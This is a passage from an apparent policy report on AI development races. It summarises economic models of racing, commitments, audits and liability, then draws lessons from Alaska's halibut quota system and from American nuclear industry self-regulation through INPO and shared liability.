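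A rule could also address each cause of racing separately. If speed no longer affected the prize, the risk would fall from 75 percent to 12. If speed still mattered but each company counted all the danger its own research adds, as it might under strict liability, the risk would fall to 33 percent. The two causes reinforce each other, because a company that counts only a third of the danger responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed. The share of the risk from racing that is due to the contest for the prize therefore depends on which cause is removed first. It is 91 percent if the contest is removed first and 39 percent if it is removed second, with an average of 65.

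These results are weaker if AI is less dangerous. Gan refitted the model to a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, a cut of 21 points instead of 69. The racing hurdle is about 7 times the common rule's instead of 33 times, and the contest's average share of the blame drops to 44 percent. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, no value of *k* fits a research share of 50 percent, because impatience and ignored danger alone push the companies past that share. Surveys that Gan cites put AI researchers' median estimate of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, which should be riskier, but someone who shares them has little reason to rely on the figures for 75 percent.

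### Lone restraint, audits and open publication

When Gan held one company at the common rule's 0.06 percent and let the other two respond, they slowed from 50 percent to 35 percent. The risk fell to 57 percent, and this fall was 27 percent of the gain from binding all three. The rivals slow down because the restrained company has almost no chance of winning. Each rival therefore already has nearly an even chance of the prize, and a further lead adds proportionally less to its expected earnings. If the prize were smaller, the rivals would respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

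Anthropic argued in 2026 that if one developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. In Gan's model, a lone pause still lowers the risk by 18 points, so the argument is too strong as a claim about safety. But it holds up as a claim about competition, because under Gan's formulas pausing cuts the cautious company's chance of winning the prize from one in three to about one in eighty.

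Audits that don't limit speed reduce risk less than one might hope. If every company had to raise its safety share from 5 percent to 25 percent, the risk under racing would fall from 75 percent to only 53.6 percent, because the companies would respond by raising their research share from 50 percent to 75 percent. If they kept it at 50 percent, the risk would be about 46 percent by Gan's formulas, so speeding up cancels roughly a quarter of the reduction. The larger problem is that even a 50 percent research share is very fast. With the same 25 percent safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

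Gan applies this to the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits, and concludes that the accord could lower the risk but would not slow the race. Real companies would probably speed up less than the companies in Gan's model. A company in the model can put 75 percent of its computing into research and 25 percent into safety, with none left for customers, because the model leaves out income from customers during the takeoff period. Real companies need that income to pay for their computing.

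In theory, open publication removes the race. If every company published its capability findings at once, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each company's research would also advance everyone's frontier and raise the danger for everyone, so each company would weigh the danger against the delay as it would under a common rule. Average research falls to the same 0.06 percent without any limit on speed.

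Gan calls this an ideal form and lists how real releases fall short of it. A delay in publishing restores part of the head start, research that a company keeps private restores the motive to race, and foreign rivals can read the findings too. The danger in the model is also mainly that AI systems will escape control. Publication looks worse if the worry is that people will use the findings to do harm.

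### When rivals can watch each other and respond

In Gan's model, each company chooses its research share once and can't change it, so none can respond when a rival speeds up. A voluntary pledge fails in this model partly because no company can retaliate. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow retaliation in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and reach a more hopeful conclusion.

The model has two companies that can change speed at any moment and see each other's progress. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed *g*, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company is level with safety knowledge or behind it. Once that company moves ahead, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible, and it grows more likely as the gap widens. Before any disaster, a company's profit rises at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at the smaller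 rate *β* with its rival's. Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

The result depends on an "effective hazard", a single number for how dangerous it is to race.

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. The left-hand factor is the extra speed from racing, and the right-hand one is how much profits grow when both companies advance together. If the danger costs less than this growth, the companies prefer the race.
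- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not. The danger now costs more than a company gains from its own extra progress, so it would rather slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing.
- Between these values, both pacing and racing are stable.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The range between them is a stag hunt, like the earlier example with a penalty between 1 and 3. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh with an effective hazard of 0.9, the leading company faces a rival that will race regardless. It earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races. This 1.5 percent difference is enough to keep the race going, although both companies would prefer pacing.

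In this model, self-interested companies can hold back without a government if the danger is large enough and each expects the other to hold back too. Faster safety research and more patient companies both make this easier. As in the repeated game between two developers, each company can deter the other from racing with a grim trigger, which is a threat to race forever once the other does.

Which model fits AI better depends on whether companies have time to respond to a rival's breach. Companies release new AI systems every few months and watch each other closely, which favors Fudenberg and Koh's model. But Gan puts three-quarters of the danger of a full-speed takeoff in its last three months, when a company that noticed a breach would have little time to respond. Fudenberg and Koh's model also has only two companies, and a threat to race is harder to use well against one cheat among five.

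### What a hidden lead does

AI companies often have stronger models in-house than on sale. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, and assume that a rival sees the capability only once it is deployed. A company that speeds up can then build a lead before its rival notices. It keeps that lead after the rival responds, and earns more from it until a disaster happens. In the middle range of danger, if the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, pacing holds only when the lag is short enough. At high danger, pacing holds whatever the lag, because a company is no better off racing, even in secret.

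The acceptable lag is very sensitive to the danger, and rivals have to find out about racing sooner when it seems less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh's formula allows a lag seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. This assumes the values of *α*, *β* and *g* from above, a discount rate of 3 as in their example, and a hazard that stays constant once the companies move past safety.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could gain from letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal work. This gives audits a use that they lack in Gan's model. Checking only safety work doesn't change the reward for speed, but an audit that lets rivals see how far a company has got can make restraint stable. The auditor would have to give rivals enough information to respond, and Gan notes that the Accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results.

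Armstrong and his co-authors had found the opposite effect in 2016, with the danger growing as teams learned more about each other's capabilities. Their teams made a single choice and could not punish anyone later, so a team could use the knowledge only to decide how far to skimp on safety. Transparency seems to help when companies can still respond to what they learn, but it may increase the danger near the end of a race, when they no longer have time to respond.

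### The number of companies and what a government can change

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed, and AGI, if anyone reaches it, is more likely to lead to disaster.

They also find a critical number of companies above which companies race even though each expects to lose from achieving AGI. Below that number, a company expects to gain from achieving it. Companies race at an expected loss because a disaster would hit all of them, whether or not they took part, as Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. To take made-up numbers, suppose that the prize is worth 6 and that AGI carries a 10 percent chance of a disaster that costs each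 company 100, whoever builds it. AGI is then worth −4 to the winner and −10 to every other company. They would all prefer that nobody built it, but if someone is going to, each would rather be the winner.

Tan's *The Suicide Region* applies similar reasoning to the United States and China, which are speeding up investment while acknowledging that AGI could cause a catastrophe. Tan proposes making whoever builds the system bear more of the losses if it fails. In the made-up example, a private liability above 6 for the winner would make winning worse than losing.

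In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the effect of limiting computing, a popular proposal, depends on the number of companies. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner. They can also make it safer when there are few companies, because each puts part of the extra into safety, but they make it less safe when there are many. A limit on computing could therefore make each success at building AGI more dangerous in an industry of two or three companies.

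A government could instead allow companies to merge, or run a cautious project of its own, which may lead private companies to slow down. After mergers, a few large companies could charge customers more, and regulatory capture would be easier. A race model leaves out these drawbacks.

Gan agrees that more companies make the race riskier, but for a different reason. In Gan's model, each new company brings its own computing, and its arrival makes every company require a greater benefit before it will delay by a month. If each company's research also adds a fixed amount of danger, individual companies may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

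The models differ more over commitments. If a company can convincingly commit to going slower and more safely, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect its competitors to slow down too, possibly to everyone's benefit. In Gan's model, competitors slow down only partly, and in some cases not at all. Whether a leader's restraint is worthwhile therefore depends on the size of the prize and on how competitors react, and nobody has measured either.

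### When penalties help

The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and co-authors studied penalties in models where successful strategies spread through a population of developers. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021), sanctions could slow developers who cut corners on safety. This was useful where cutting corners benefited the individual developer but left the group worse off. Where the risk was low enough that fast development was better overall, the same sanctions held back innovation for little gain. Rewards for safe developers avoided this problem in several of the modeled cases.

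A regulator seldom knows the level of risk in advance, so it could easily choose the wrong policy. *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022), by Han and three co-authors, proposes a way to avoid this problem: developers choose whether to make a binding promise to act safely, and only those who break the promise face a sanction. In the model, this worked well for a short race at every level of risk they considered. The companies' promises between 2023 and 2026 were also voluntary, but carried no sanction.

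### An AI race with real people

All these models assume that companies calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and immediately paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize.

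Unsafe choices raised a participant's own risk of a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Someone who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk, and someone who chose it half the time faced half that risk. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Only winners and those who tied could suffer a setback.

Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished and 338 entered the main analysis, which covers 2,888 decisions. Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected a participant's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis. Participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did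 not predict Unsafe play.

The group with a 10 percent maximum chose Unsafe more often, 64 percent of the time. But the researchers added this group after seeing the first results, and about 69 percent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other groups. After the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds and for the link between the two people in each pair, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

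The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival did. In the simpler versions of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. This fits earlier experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which many people copy the other player's last move. It also gives some support to Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that competitors respond to each other.

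The evidence is weaker for the finding in the paper's title, that people who were behind chose Unsafe more often. The regression shows this clearly only after a round in which both participants had played Safe, and only in the version that also accounts for a participant's first move. After participants had chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates point slightly the other way. In the type of analysis the researchers preregistered, the effects of the rival's last choice and of race position both narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers warn against reading any of these links as cause and effect.

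### What the payoffs rewarded

The game's payoffs may explain much of this. The table shows average earnings in points for a nine-round race in which both people stick to one choice.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| **60%** | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| **90%** | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones, so the players have no shared reason for caution. Han's earlier models give reason to avoid sanctions in this kind of case. At 60 and 90 percent, two Safe players earn far more than two Unsafe ones.

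However, participants could change their choice between rounds, and a single extra Unsafe round was enough to win. Someone who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds against a rival who always played Safe faced only a ninth of the maximum risk. Even when the maximum risk was 90 percent, this earned 99 points on average instead of 59. Players therefore benefited from staying slightly ahead of their rival, which required watching what the rival did. Whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent mattered much less, which may be why the first hypothesis failed.

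The rule about setbacks also gave people who were behind a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. Losers could not suffer a setback, so someone too far behind to catch up risked nothing by choosing Unsafe and earned more in each round. A real AI company that is behind has no such protection, because its system can still cause an accident.

The experiment also leaves out the main reason to worry about an AI race, which is the shared danger that the models add to the contest for a prize. Unsafe participants risked only their own earnings. Every participant also had a rival, and without a group that played alone, the results can't show that competition made people less safe. How people play for a £2 prize is also weak evidence of how a company's board would act with billions at stake and lawyers advising it.

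The copying of rivals still deserves further study, because a common rule with good verification would remove what people seemed to react to. Fernández Domingos and Han propose new versions of the game with monitoring, binding commitments, liability or a coordinated slowdown. A version in which one player's setback also cost the other player money would better resemble the problem AI companies face.

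## Halibut fishing in Alaska: dividing the catch in advance

In Gan's model, the danger fell sharply once speed no longer affected which AI company won the prize. Alaska's halibut fishery made a similar change in 1995. Before that, the boats that fished fastest took the most. Since then, each quota holder has owned a fixed percentage of the catch and can take it at any time in a season of about eight months.

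### A limit that protected the fish and endangered the crews

Halibut are large flatfish that live near the seabed, and crews catch them on long lines of baited hooks. Canada and the United States agreed by treaty in 1923 to manage the stock together. Wilson, Stewart and Hicks, who work for the commission that the treaty created, call it the first international agreement to jointly manage a marine fishery. The commission sets a total allowable catch for each area.

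Until 1995 Alaska's halibut fishery had no cap on the number of boats. Any fish a crew hadn't caught when the season closed went to somebody else, so owners added boats and gear, the fleet caught the limit sooner, and managers shortened the season. From 1992 to 1994, some areas opened for as little as four days a year, according to the *Twenty-Year Review of the Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota Management* (2016) by the North Pacific Fishery Management Council, the regional body that manages federal fisheries off Alaska. Fishermen called the 24-hour openings derbies. "Young men loved the action," the retired fisherman Clem Tillion recalled in Jiang's radio report *Once Prone To Danger On The High Seas, New System Protects Alaska* (2015).

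A crew that stayed in port during a storm could lose much of its halibut income for the year. Crews also set more hooks than they could haul back before the closing hour, and the abandoned lines went on killing fish. Processing plants received so much halibut at once that they froze most of it. Managers struggled to stop such a short season at the right moment, so the fleet landed an average of 48.2 million pounds a year in the three years before the change, against a total limit of 47.1 million.

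The fleet had once tried to slow down on its own. From the early 1930s until 1942, it ran a program called "curtailment" to spread out landings and steady the price. The US Justice Department investigated the program for restraint of trade and found none. National Fisherman's *Significant economic developments in the Pacific halibut fishery* concludes that only the commission's legal restraints really limited production.

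### Two boats and a hundred tons

Suppose two boats share a catch limit of 100 tons, and each ton sells for $1,000. A boat that fishes steadily lands 5 tons a day. A boat that races lands 15 tons a day, but spends an extra $15,000 over the season on gear, crew and repairs. The table shows one boat's income minus the cost of racing, in thousands of dollars.

| | Rival fishes steadily | Rival races |
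|---|---|---|
| **One total limit, boat fishes steadily** | 50 | 25 |
| **One total limit, boat races** | 60 | 35 |
| **Fixed shares, boat fishes steadily** | 50 | 50 |
| **Fixed shares, boat races** | 35 | 35 |

When only the total catch is limited, a boat earns $10,000 more by racing than by fishing steadily, whatever its rival does. Both boats therefore race. They finish in just over three days instead of ten, and each earns $15,000 less than if both had fished steadily. The fish are no worse off, since the boats take 100 tons either way.

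If each boat instead has the right to land 50 tons, racing still costs $15,000 but brings in no extra fish. Each skipper then does better by fishing steadily, even if the other is expected to race, so neither trust between them nor a fine for racing is needed.

A boat can still earn another $1,000 by secretly landing a 51st ton, so officials have to count the fish. They can do this at the dock, which is much easier than judging whether a crew at sea is working too fast.

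### Who received the shares

The Council began discussing limits on entry in the late 1970s and chose individual quotas in December 1991. Seattle boat owners favored limits on entry. Most of the Alaskan fleet opposed them, fearing that the Seattle owners would get a large part of the shares because their past catches were larger.

The Council gave shares to people who had owned or leased a boat that landed halibut between 1988 and 1990, in proportion to their catch in their best five years from 1984 to 1990. It deliberately chose 1990 as the last year. If catches during the negotiations had counted, everyone would have had a reason to fish harder to build up a record, and the plan to end the race would have made it worse for several years. Excluded fishermen sued over the cut-off and lost.

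A share is a percentage of an area's catch limit, and managers convert that percentage into pounds each year. If the limit is 10 million pounds, someone with 0.1 percent may land 10,000 pounds. Holders can sell their shares, but the Council capped how much one person could hold and restricted trade between classes of boat to protect small vessels. Newcomers must work at least 150 days on a commercial fishing crew before they can buy shares.

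### What happened to the race

| | Average for 1992–94 | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Days fished, as a share of the longest season allowed** | 1% | 68–81% each year to 2014 |
| **Landings compared with the limit** | 102% | Below 100% every year to 2015 |
| **Halibut killed by lost gear, per year** | 1.13 million pounds | 0.04–0.38 million pounds |
| **Share of halibut processed as fresh fish** | Just under 20% | 48% on average to 2014 |

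These figures come from the North Pacific Fishery Management Council, with the lost-gear average and the percentage of the limit calculated from them. The changes that depended on the crews were immediate. Halibut deaths from lost gear fell from 1.3 million pounds in 1994 to 0.23 million in 1995. The switch to fresh fish took longer because the plants had been built for freezing.

Fishermen also earned more per pound. Revenue divided by landings was about $1.80 a pound before the change and $3.35 in 2003, both in 2010 dollars. The fleet landed more halibut in 2003 than in the earlier years, so a shortage of Alaskan halibut doesn't explain the higher price. Demand may have grown for other reasons, though.

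Sablefish, a deeper-water species, came under the same quota program on the same day as halibut, but the race to catch it had been milder, with some areas open for 51 days a year. Its price rose less than halibut's. This fits the idea that quotas help most where the race was worst, but the comparison is only a rough check. Sablefish went mainly to export markets that wanted it frozen, so it also had less to gain from a longer season.

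The new system faced a hard test when the halibut limit fell 73 percent, from 59 million pounds in 2003 to 16 million in 2014. A shrinking catch would have made the race even more desperate under the old rules, but with quotas the season stayed long and landings stayed within the limit.

Shares did not stop the halibut stock from declining. Biologists attribute the decline to slower growth and weaker generations of young fish, and have found no direct link to the quotas. Conservation still depended on the total catch the commission set, since the shares only affected how boats competed under that limit.

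### The safety record is less clear

An analysis covering 1991 to 2000 found that rates of death and of search and rescue missions fell significantly after the change, and nobody in the fleet died in the three years that followed. In an appendix to the Council's review, Samantha Case and two colleagues at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health counted 32 deaths from 1991 to 2015, 15 of them after 2000. Adjusted for the shrinking workforce, the death rate showed no statistically significant trend over the whole period.

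The comparison has only four years of data from before the quotas, and new Coast Guard safety rules introduced at about the same time could account for some of the early improvement. The later deaths also show that safety still depended on the crews' decisions. Severe weather contributed to all four vessel disasters that killed crew members between 2001 and 2014. Four more people drowned after falling overboard, none of them wearing a flotation device. A skipper with a quota can wait for better weather, but may still misjudge it or have other reasons to go out.

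One such reason comes from the quota market, where some holders stay ashore and hire a skipper to catch their fish. The holder typically keeps 50 to 60 percent of the revenue, and the skipper pays the crew and running costs from the rest. *The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota*, by the Council's reviewers Szymkowiak, Marrinan and Kasperski, cites evidence that safety decisions can suffer when high lease payments reduce fishermen's profits. Hired skippers caught 13 percent of the quota halibut in 1995, 46 percent in 2010 and 38 percent in 2014.

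### Other fisheries, and the problem of comparison

Quotas have slowed the race elsewhere too. In a study of US fisheries, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) found longer seasons under catch shares, the general name for such systems. Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008) found that, worldwide, fisheries with catch shares were less likely to have collapsed.

The finding about collapse is harder to interpret, because governments don't hand out shares at random. They may choose valuable fisheries with good scientists and reliable landing records, which would have been less likely to collapse anyway. They may also introduce shares when a fishery is already in trouble, which would make shares look less effective than they are. And most share systems come with an enforced limit on the total catch, so comparing them with fisheries that have no such limit attributes some of the limit's effect to the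 shares.

The Alaska case avoids part of this problem because halibut had a total catch limit both before and after 1995. The Council's reviewers still decline to make causal claims, because markets and other regulations changed too. But it is hard to think of another cause that could have lengthened the season from a few days to eight months in a single year.

### Who paid for it

The first holders received their shares free and could later sell them, so the next generation had to buy theirs. Many of the original shares were tiny. Knapp (1997) reports in *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program* that in November 1995 about 57 percent of holders together held less than 11 percent of the quota. The most common complaint in his survey was that a share was too small to be worth fishing.

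The halibut fleet then consolidated, and by 2014 it had 73 percent fewer boats and 44 percent fewer quota holders, as Szymkowiak and colleagues report. The Council had wanted a smaller fleet but had set no target size. The halibut and sablefish fisheries together probably lost several thousand crew jobs. Crew members who stayed told the reviewers that their earnings had become steadier and generally higher, even though their percentage of the boat's revenue had shrunk. They had received no quota shares in 1995, and with fewer jobs available they had less bargaining power.

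Newcomers held 56 percent of the halibut quota by 2015, but people were entering at a much lower rate than in the early years. Quota prices had risen, and banks increasingly wanted borrowers to have income from other fisheries, many of which had closed to newcomers. The Council's limits on trading kept small boats in the fishery, but one study estimated that they had lowered the value of the halibut quota by about $117 million.

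Quotas also give crews a reason to throw fish back. A holder with a fixed number of pounds earns more by keeping large halibut, which sell for more per pound, and discarding small ones. The rules forbid discarding halibut of legal size while anyone aboard has quota left for them, but halibut boats carried no observers until 2013, so nobody knows how well crews obeyed. Estimated deaths among undersized halibut, which crews must throw back, averaged about 39 percent higher after the change to quotas. But halibut were also growing more slowly, so more of them would have been undersized anyway.

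### Communities without tradable shares

Fishing communities can also end a race for fish without tradable shares. Most of the fishing groups in Ostrom's collection relied on their own informal rules. If a village assigns each family a fishing spot, or rotates the spots, a family gains little by rushing, and nobody can sell the village's access to an outsider.

Such rules suit places where the users know one another and can see who is fishing. A village system would have been hard to run for Alaska's halibut fleet, which had thousands of participants spread from Seattle to the Aleutian Islands. The fleet's own attempt at restraint in the 1930s had done little. But Alaska has tried letting communities hold shares within a larger quota system. Villages on the Bering Sea received their own allocation of halibut, and the Council later allowed certain communities on the Gulf of Alaska to buy quota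 and lease it to residents.

### Why shares worked for halibut

The catch was easier to divide because it was measured in pounds. The Council could give one person 0.1 percent of the catch and another 0.2 percent, and those percentages still applied when the total changed. The division was imperfect, because a pound of large halibut is worth more than a pound of small halibut. A lead in AI has no comparable unit. A regulator could divide some of the resources that produce a lead, such as computing power, but the company that used its share best could still win most of the customers.

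Officials could also count what each holder brought ashore. The system worked well for landings but much less well for discards, which happened out of sight. Holders pay for management and enforcement through a fee on the value of their catch. The fee reached its legal maximum of 3 percent in 2015.

Newcomers had to buy shares from existing holders, so a new boat didn't shrink anyone else's share. The treaty with Canada kept the Canadian fleet from taking whatever the Americans left. The arrangement left out charter boats, which take paying anglers out for the same fish. In 2014 managers set a combined limit for commercial and charter fishing in the two main areas and gave the charter boats a percentage of it.

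The shares also gave their holders a stake in the fishery's future, because a healthy stock makes a share worth more, but this stake is only a weak restraint on each holder. Someone with a quarter of one percent of the quota who lands an illegal ton keeps all the money from it and bears only about a quarter of one percent of any damage to future catches. Holders therefore have good reason to want the managers to police everyone else, even though ownership gives them little reason to police themselves.

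## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island: shared liability and peer inspection

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that run American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants with the help of staff on loan from other members. These companies therefore do some of their industry's policing themselves, whereas halibut quota holders left that job to the government, even though they had good reason to want the rest of the fleet policed.

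### Why one accident threatened every owner

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Payments for damage to the public came to only about $71 million in current dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The industry suffered much more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a backlash from the public and regulators that hurt the profits of all the owners and slowed the building of new plants. The standard account of how the owners responded is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1996), which draws on more than a hundred interviews and describes safety practices before the accident as appalling.

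Owners had an incentive to skimp on training because they kept the savings, while the whole industry shared the damage an accident did to its reputation. If that damage fell equally on a hundred reactors, the owner of one would bear 1 percent of it.

Shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both companies began to come out. The companies then abruptly settled under pressure from other plant owners who wanted to avoid more bad publicity.

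Cooperation was easier because American reactors then belonged to utilities whose prices the government regulated and which did not compete with each other for customers. An owner therefore lost little by teaching another how to run its plant more safely.

### Inspections, grades and insurance

INPO's founders acted on the recommendation of a panel President Carter had appointed to investigate the accident (Claims Journal, 2010). By 2011 INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. After an inspection, the team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive, and INPO gives the plant a numerical grade; in the 1980s the worst was 5.

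INPO shows its grades to chief executives but keeps them from the public. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed this confidentiality among the things that hold operators to account, along with tough language, follow-up visits, pressure from the rest of the industry and insurance rates. Plant staff may speak more frankly to inspectors who won't publish what they hear, but outsiders can't check whether INPO grades honestly.

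Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, sets the insurance rates. An operator has to belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's inspections influence the premium. A bad grade can therefore cost an operator money every year, even without an accident, and an operator that left INPO would also lose its NEIL coverage.

The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up INPO and can take away an operator's licence. Trout cites research by Gunningham and Rees suggesting that the industry keeps policing itself partly because it fears stricter regulation if it stops.

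### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a test of how well these pressures worked on a stubborn operator, the Philadelphia Electric Company. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a confidential letter to a committee of the company's board. The company's president, John Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January, saying it raised no new substantive issues.

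INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant a grade of 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive about the managers' defensive attitude, met him privately and sent a team back to check on progress. In November 1986 INPO improved the grade from 5 to 4.

On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The company's internal investigation collected allegations that nearly every control room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some point in the preceding months. Witnesses described operators playing video games and having rubber-band fights, and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

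Managers blamed the operators, while Pate blamed headquarters. INPO had to press hard even to read the interview records. In September 1987 it inspected the plant again and again rated it 5. Pate's letter went over the executives' heads to the board. Austin resigned on 3 February, five days after forwarding it, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, follows Rees in crediting INPO with forcing out both the chief executive and the chief operating officer. In April the new chief executive told regulators that the shutdown order had been necessary (NRC, 1988). Later that year the NRC gave the company the largest fine it had yet imposed on a utility.

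To its inspectors' credit, INPO had seen the problem more than two years before the shutdown, but it also raised the plant's grade less than five months before. Its private warnings did not change the company's behavior. The company shut the plant down only when the NRC ordered it to, and the leadership changed only after the shutdown gave the board a reason to listen. Competition can't explain the neglect, because Philadelphia Electric was a price-regulated utility.

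### How much safer the plants became

After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission held INPO up as a model for oil companies. In its report, quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission described far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns per year and a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s. It credited INPO with these gains only "in part".

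INPO's effect is hard to measure more exactly because researchers have no comparable group of American plants without it. The NRC was also regulating the plants in those years, and the Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), often a critic of the agency, credits the NRC's interventions with repairing the safety culture at several of them. Operators also gained experience, and many reactors later changed owners.

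The fact that the United States has not had another Three Mile Island is only weak evidence that safety improved. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC commissioner who said in 1985 that the agency put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50 percent. At those odds, the country had about an even chance of avoiding one even if safety had never improved. POGO also collected complaints that the NRC was leaving the industry to regulate itself. An effective INPO could make self-regulation easier to defend, and so weaken the threat of NRC intervention that keeps INPO's members in line.

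### What one owner owes for another's accident

Reactor owners also share the cost of accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, they buy private insurance against harm to the public, now $500 million for each site, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Since Congress amended the act in 1975, all the owners have had to contribute when an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. They pay nothing in advance, but after such an accident they split the excess equally per reactor, up to a limit.

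The Congressional Research Service reports that 95 reactors are covered and that an owner can owe at most $24.7 million per reactor per year. The American Nuclear Society puts the insurance and the pool together at about $16.1 billion, which implies a total limit of roughly $165 million per reactor. The NRC adjusts these amounts for inflation every five years, most recently in 2023, according to Morgan Lewis' *Large Increases to Price-Anderson Act Secondary-Layer Protection in Inflation Adjustments* (2023).

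The table shows what an owner would owe for an accident at somebody else's plant.

| Damage to the public | Owed per reactor | Owed by an owner of four reactors | Years to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$1 billion** | $5 million | $21 million | 1 |
| **$3 billion** | $26 million | $105 million | 2 |
| **$10 billion** | $100 million | $400 million | 5 |
| **$50 billion** | about $165 million | about $660 million | 7 |

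In a $10 billion accident, insurance pays the first $500 million. Reactor companies pay the remaining $9.5 billion, which is $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. The company that caused the accident pays the same amount per reactor as the others.

Shared liability gives owners a much stronger reason to police each other than to police themselves. Suppose a safety upgrade at one reactor costs its owner $100,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by one in 10,000. The upgrade saves an average of $1 million a year, of which the insurer saves $50,000, the owners of the other 94 reactors save $940,000, and the owner who pays for it saves only $10,000 in contributions to the pool. That owner would also lose its reactor in an accident, which is a better reason for care. But the savings on pool contributions alone would not justify buying the upgrade, while the other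 owners would gladly make it do so, and INPO gives them the means.

The pool had existed for four years before Three Mile Island, but the owners had not built anything like INPO. Trout suggests this was because they would pay into the pool only after a disaster, whereas NEIL charges its members premiums in advance. The accident cost the pool nothing because the claims stayed well within the first layer of insurance, and no American accident has drawn on the pool since. The owners acted in 1979 because their business as a whole was under threat.

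### Does the cap subsidise risk?

After a $50 billion accident, insurance and the pool would leave about $34 billion unpaid. Victims could get more only if Congress approved it, and the act does not specify where the money would come from. Critics therefore regard the cap as a subsidy. Owners pay nothing in advance for the risk above the cap, which makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is and gives them less reason to prevent the worst accidents.

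The size of the subsidy depends on the probability of a severe accident, which nobody knows well. If each reactor has a one in 100,000 chance per year of a $50 billion accident, the expected unpaid damage is $340,000 per reactor per year. If the chance is one in 10,000, it is $3.4 million.

Trout (2024) defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy limits liability anyway. If the law sets the cap well above what a company could pay alone and makes insurance compulsory, victims can collect more than they could from a company with unlimited liability and little money. This is a good answer to the claim that the cap harms victims, but a weaker one to the complaint about price, because owners still don't pay for the largest accidents. European governments acknowledge their share more openly. Under the Paris Convention, a nuclear liability treaty, private insurance provides at least €700 million,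 the country concerned at least €500 million and the member states together at least €300 million, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

### The chemical industry tries it without inspectors

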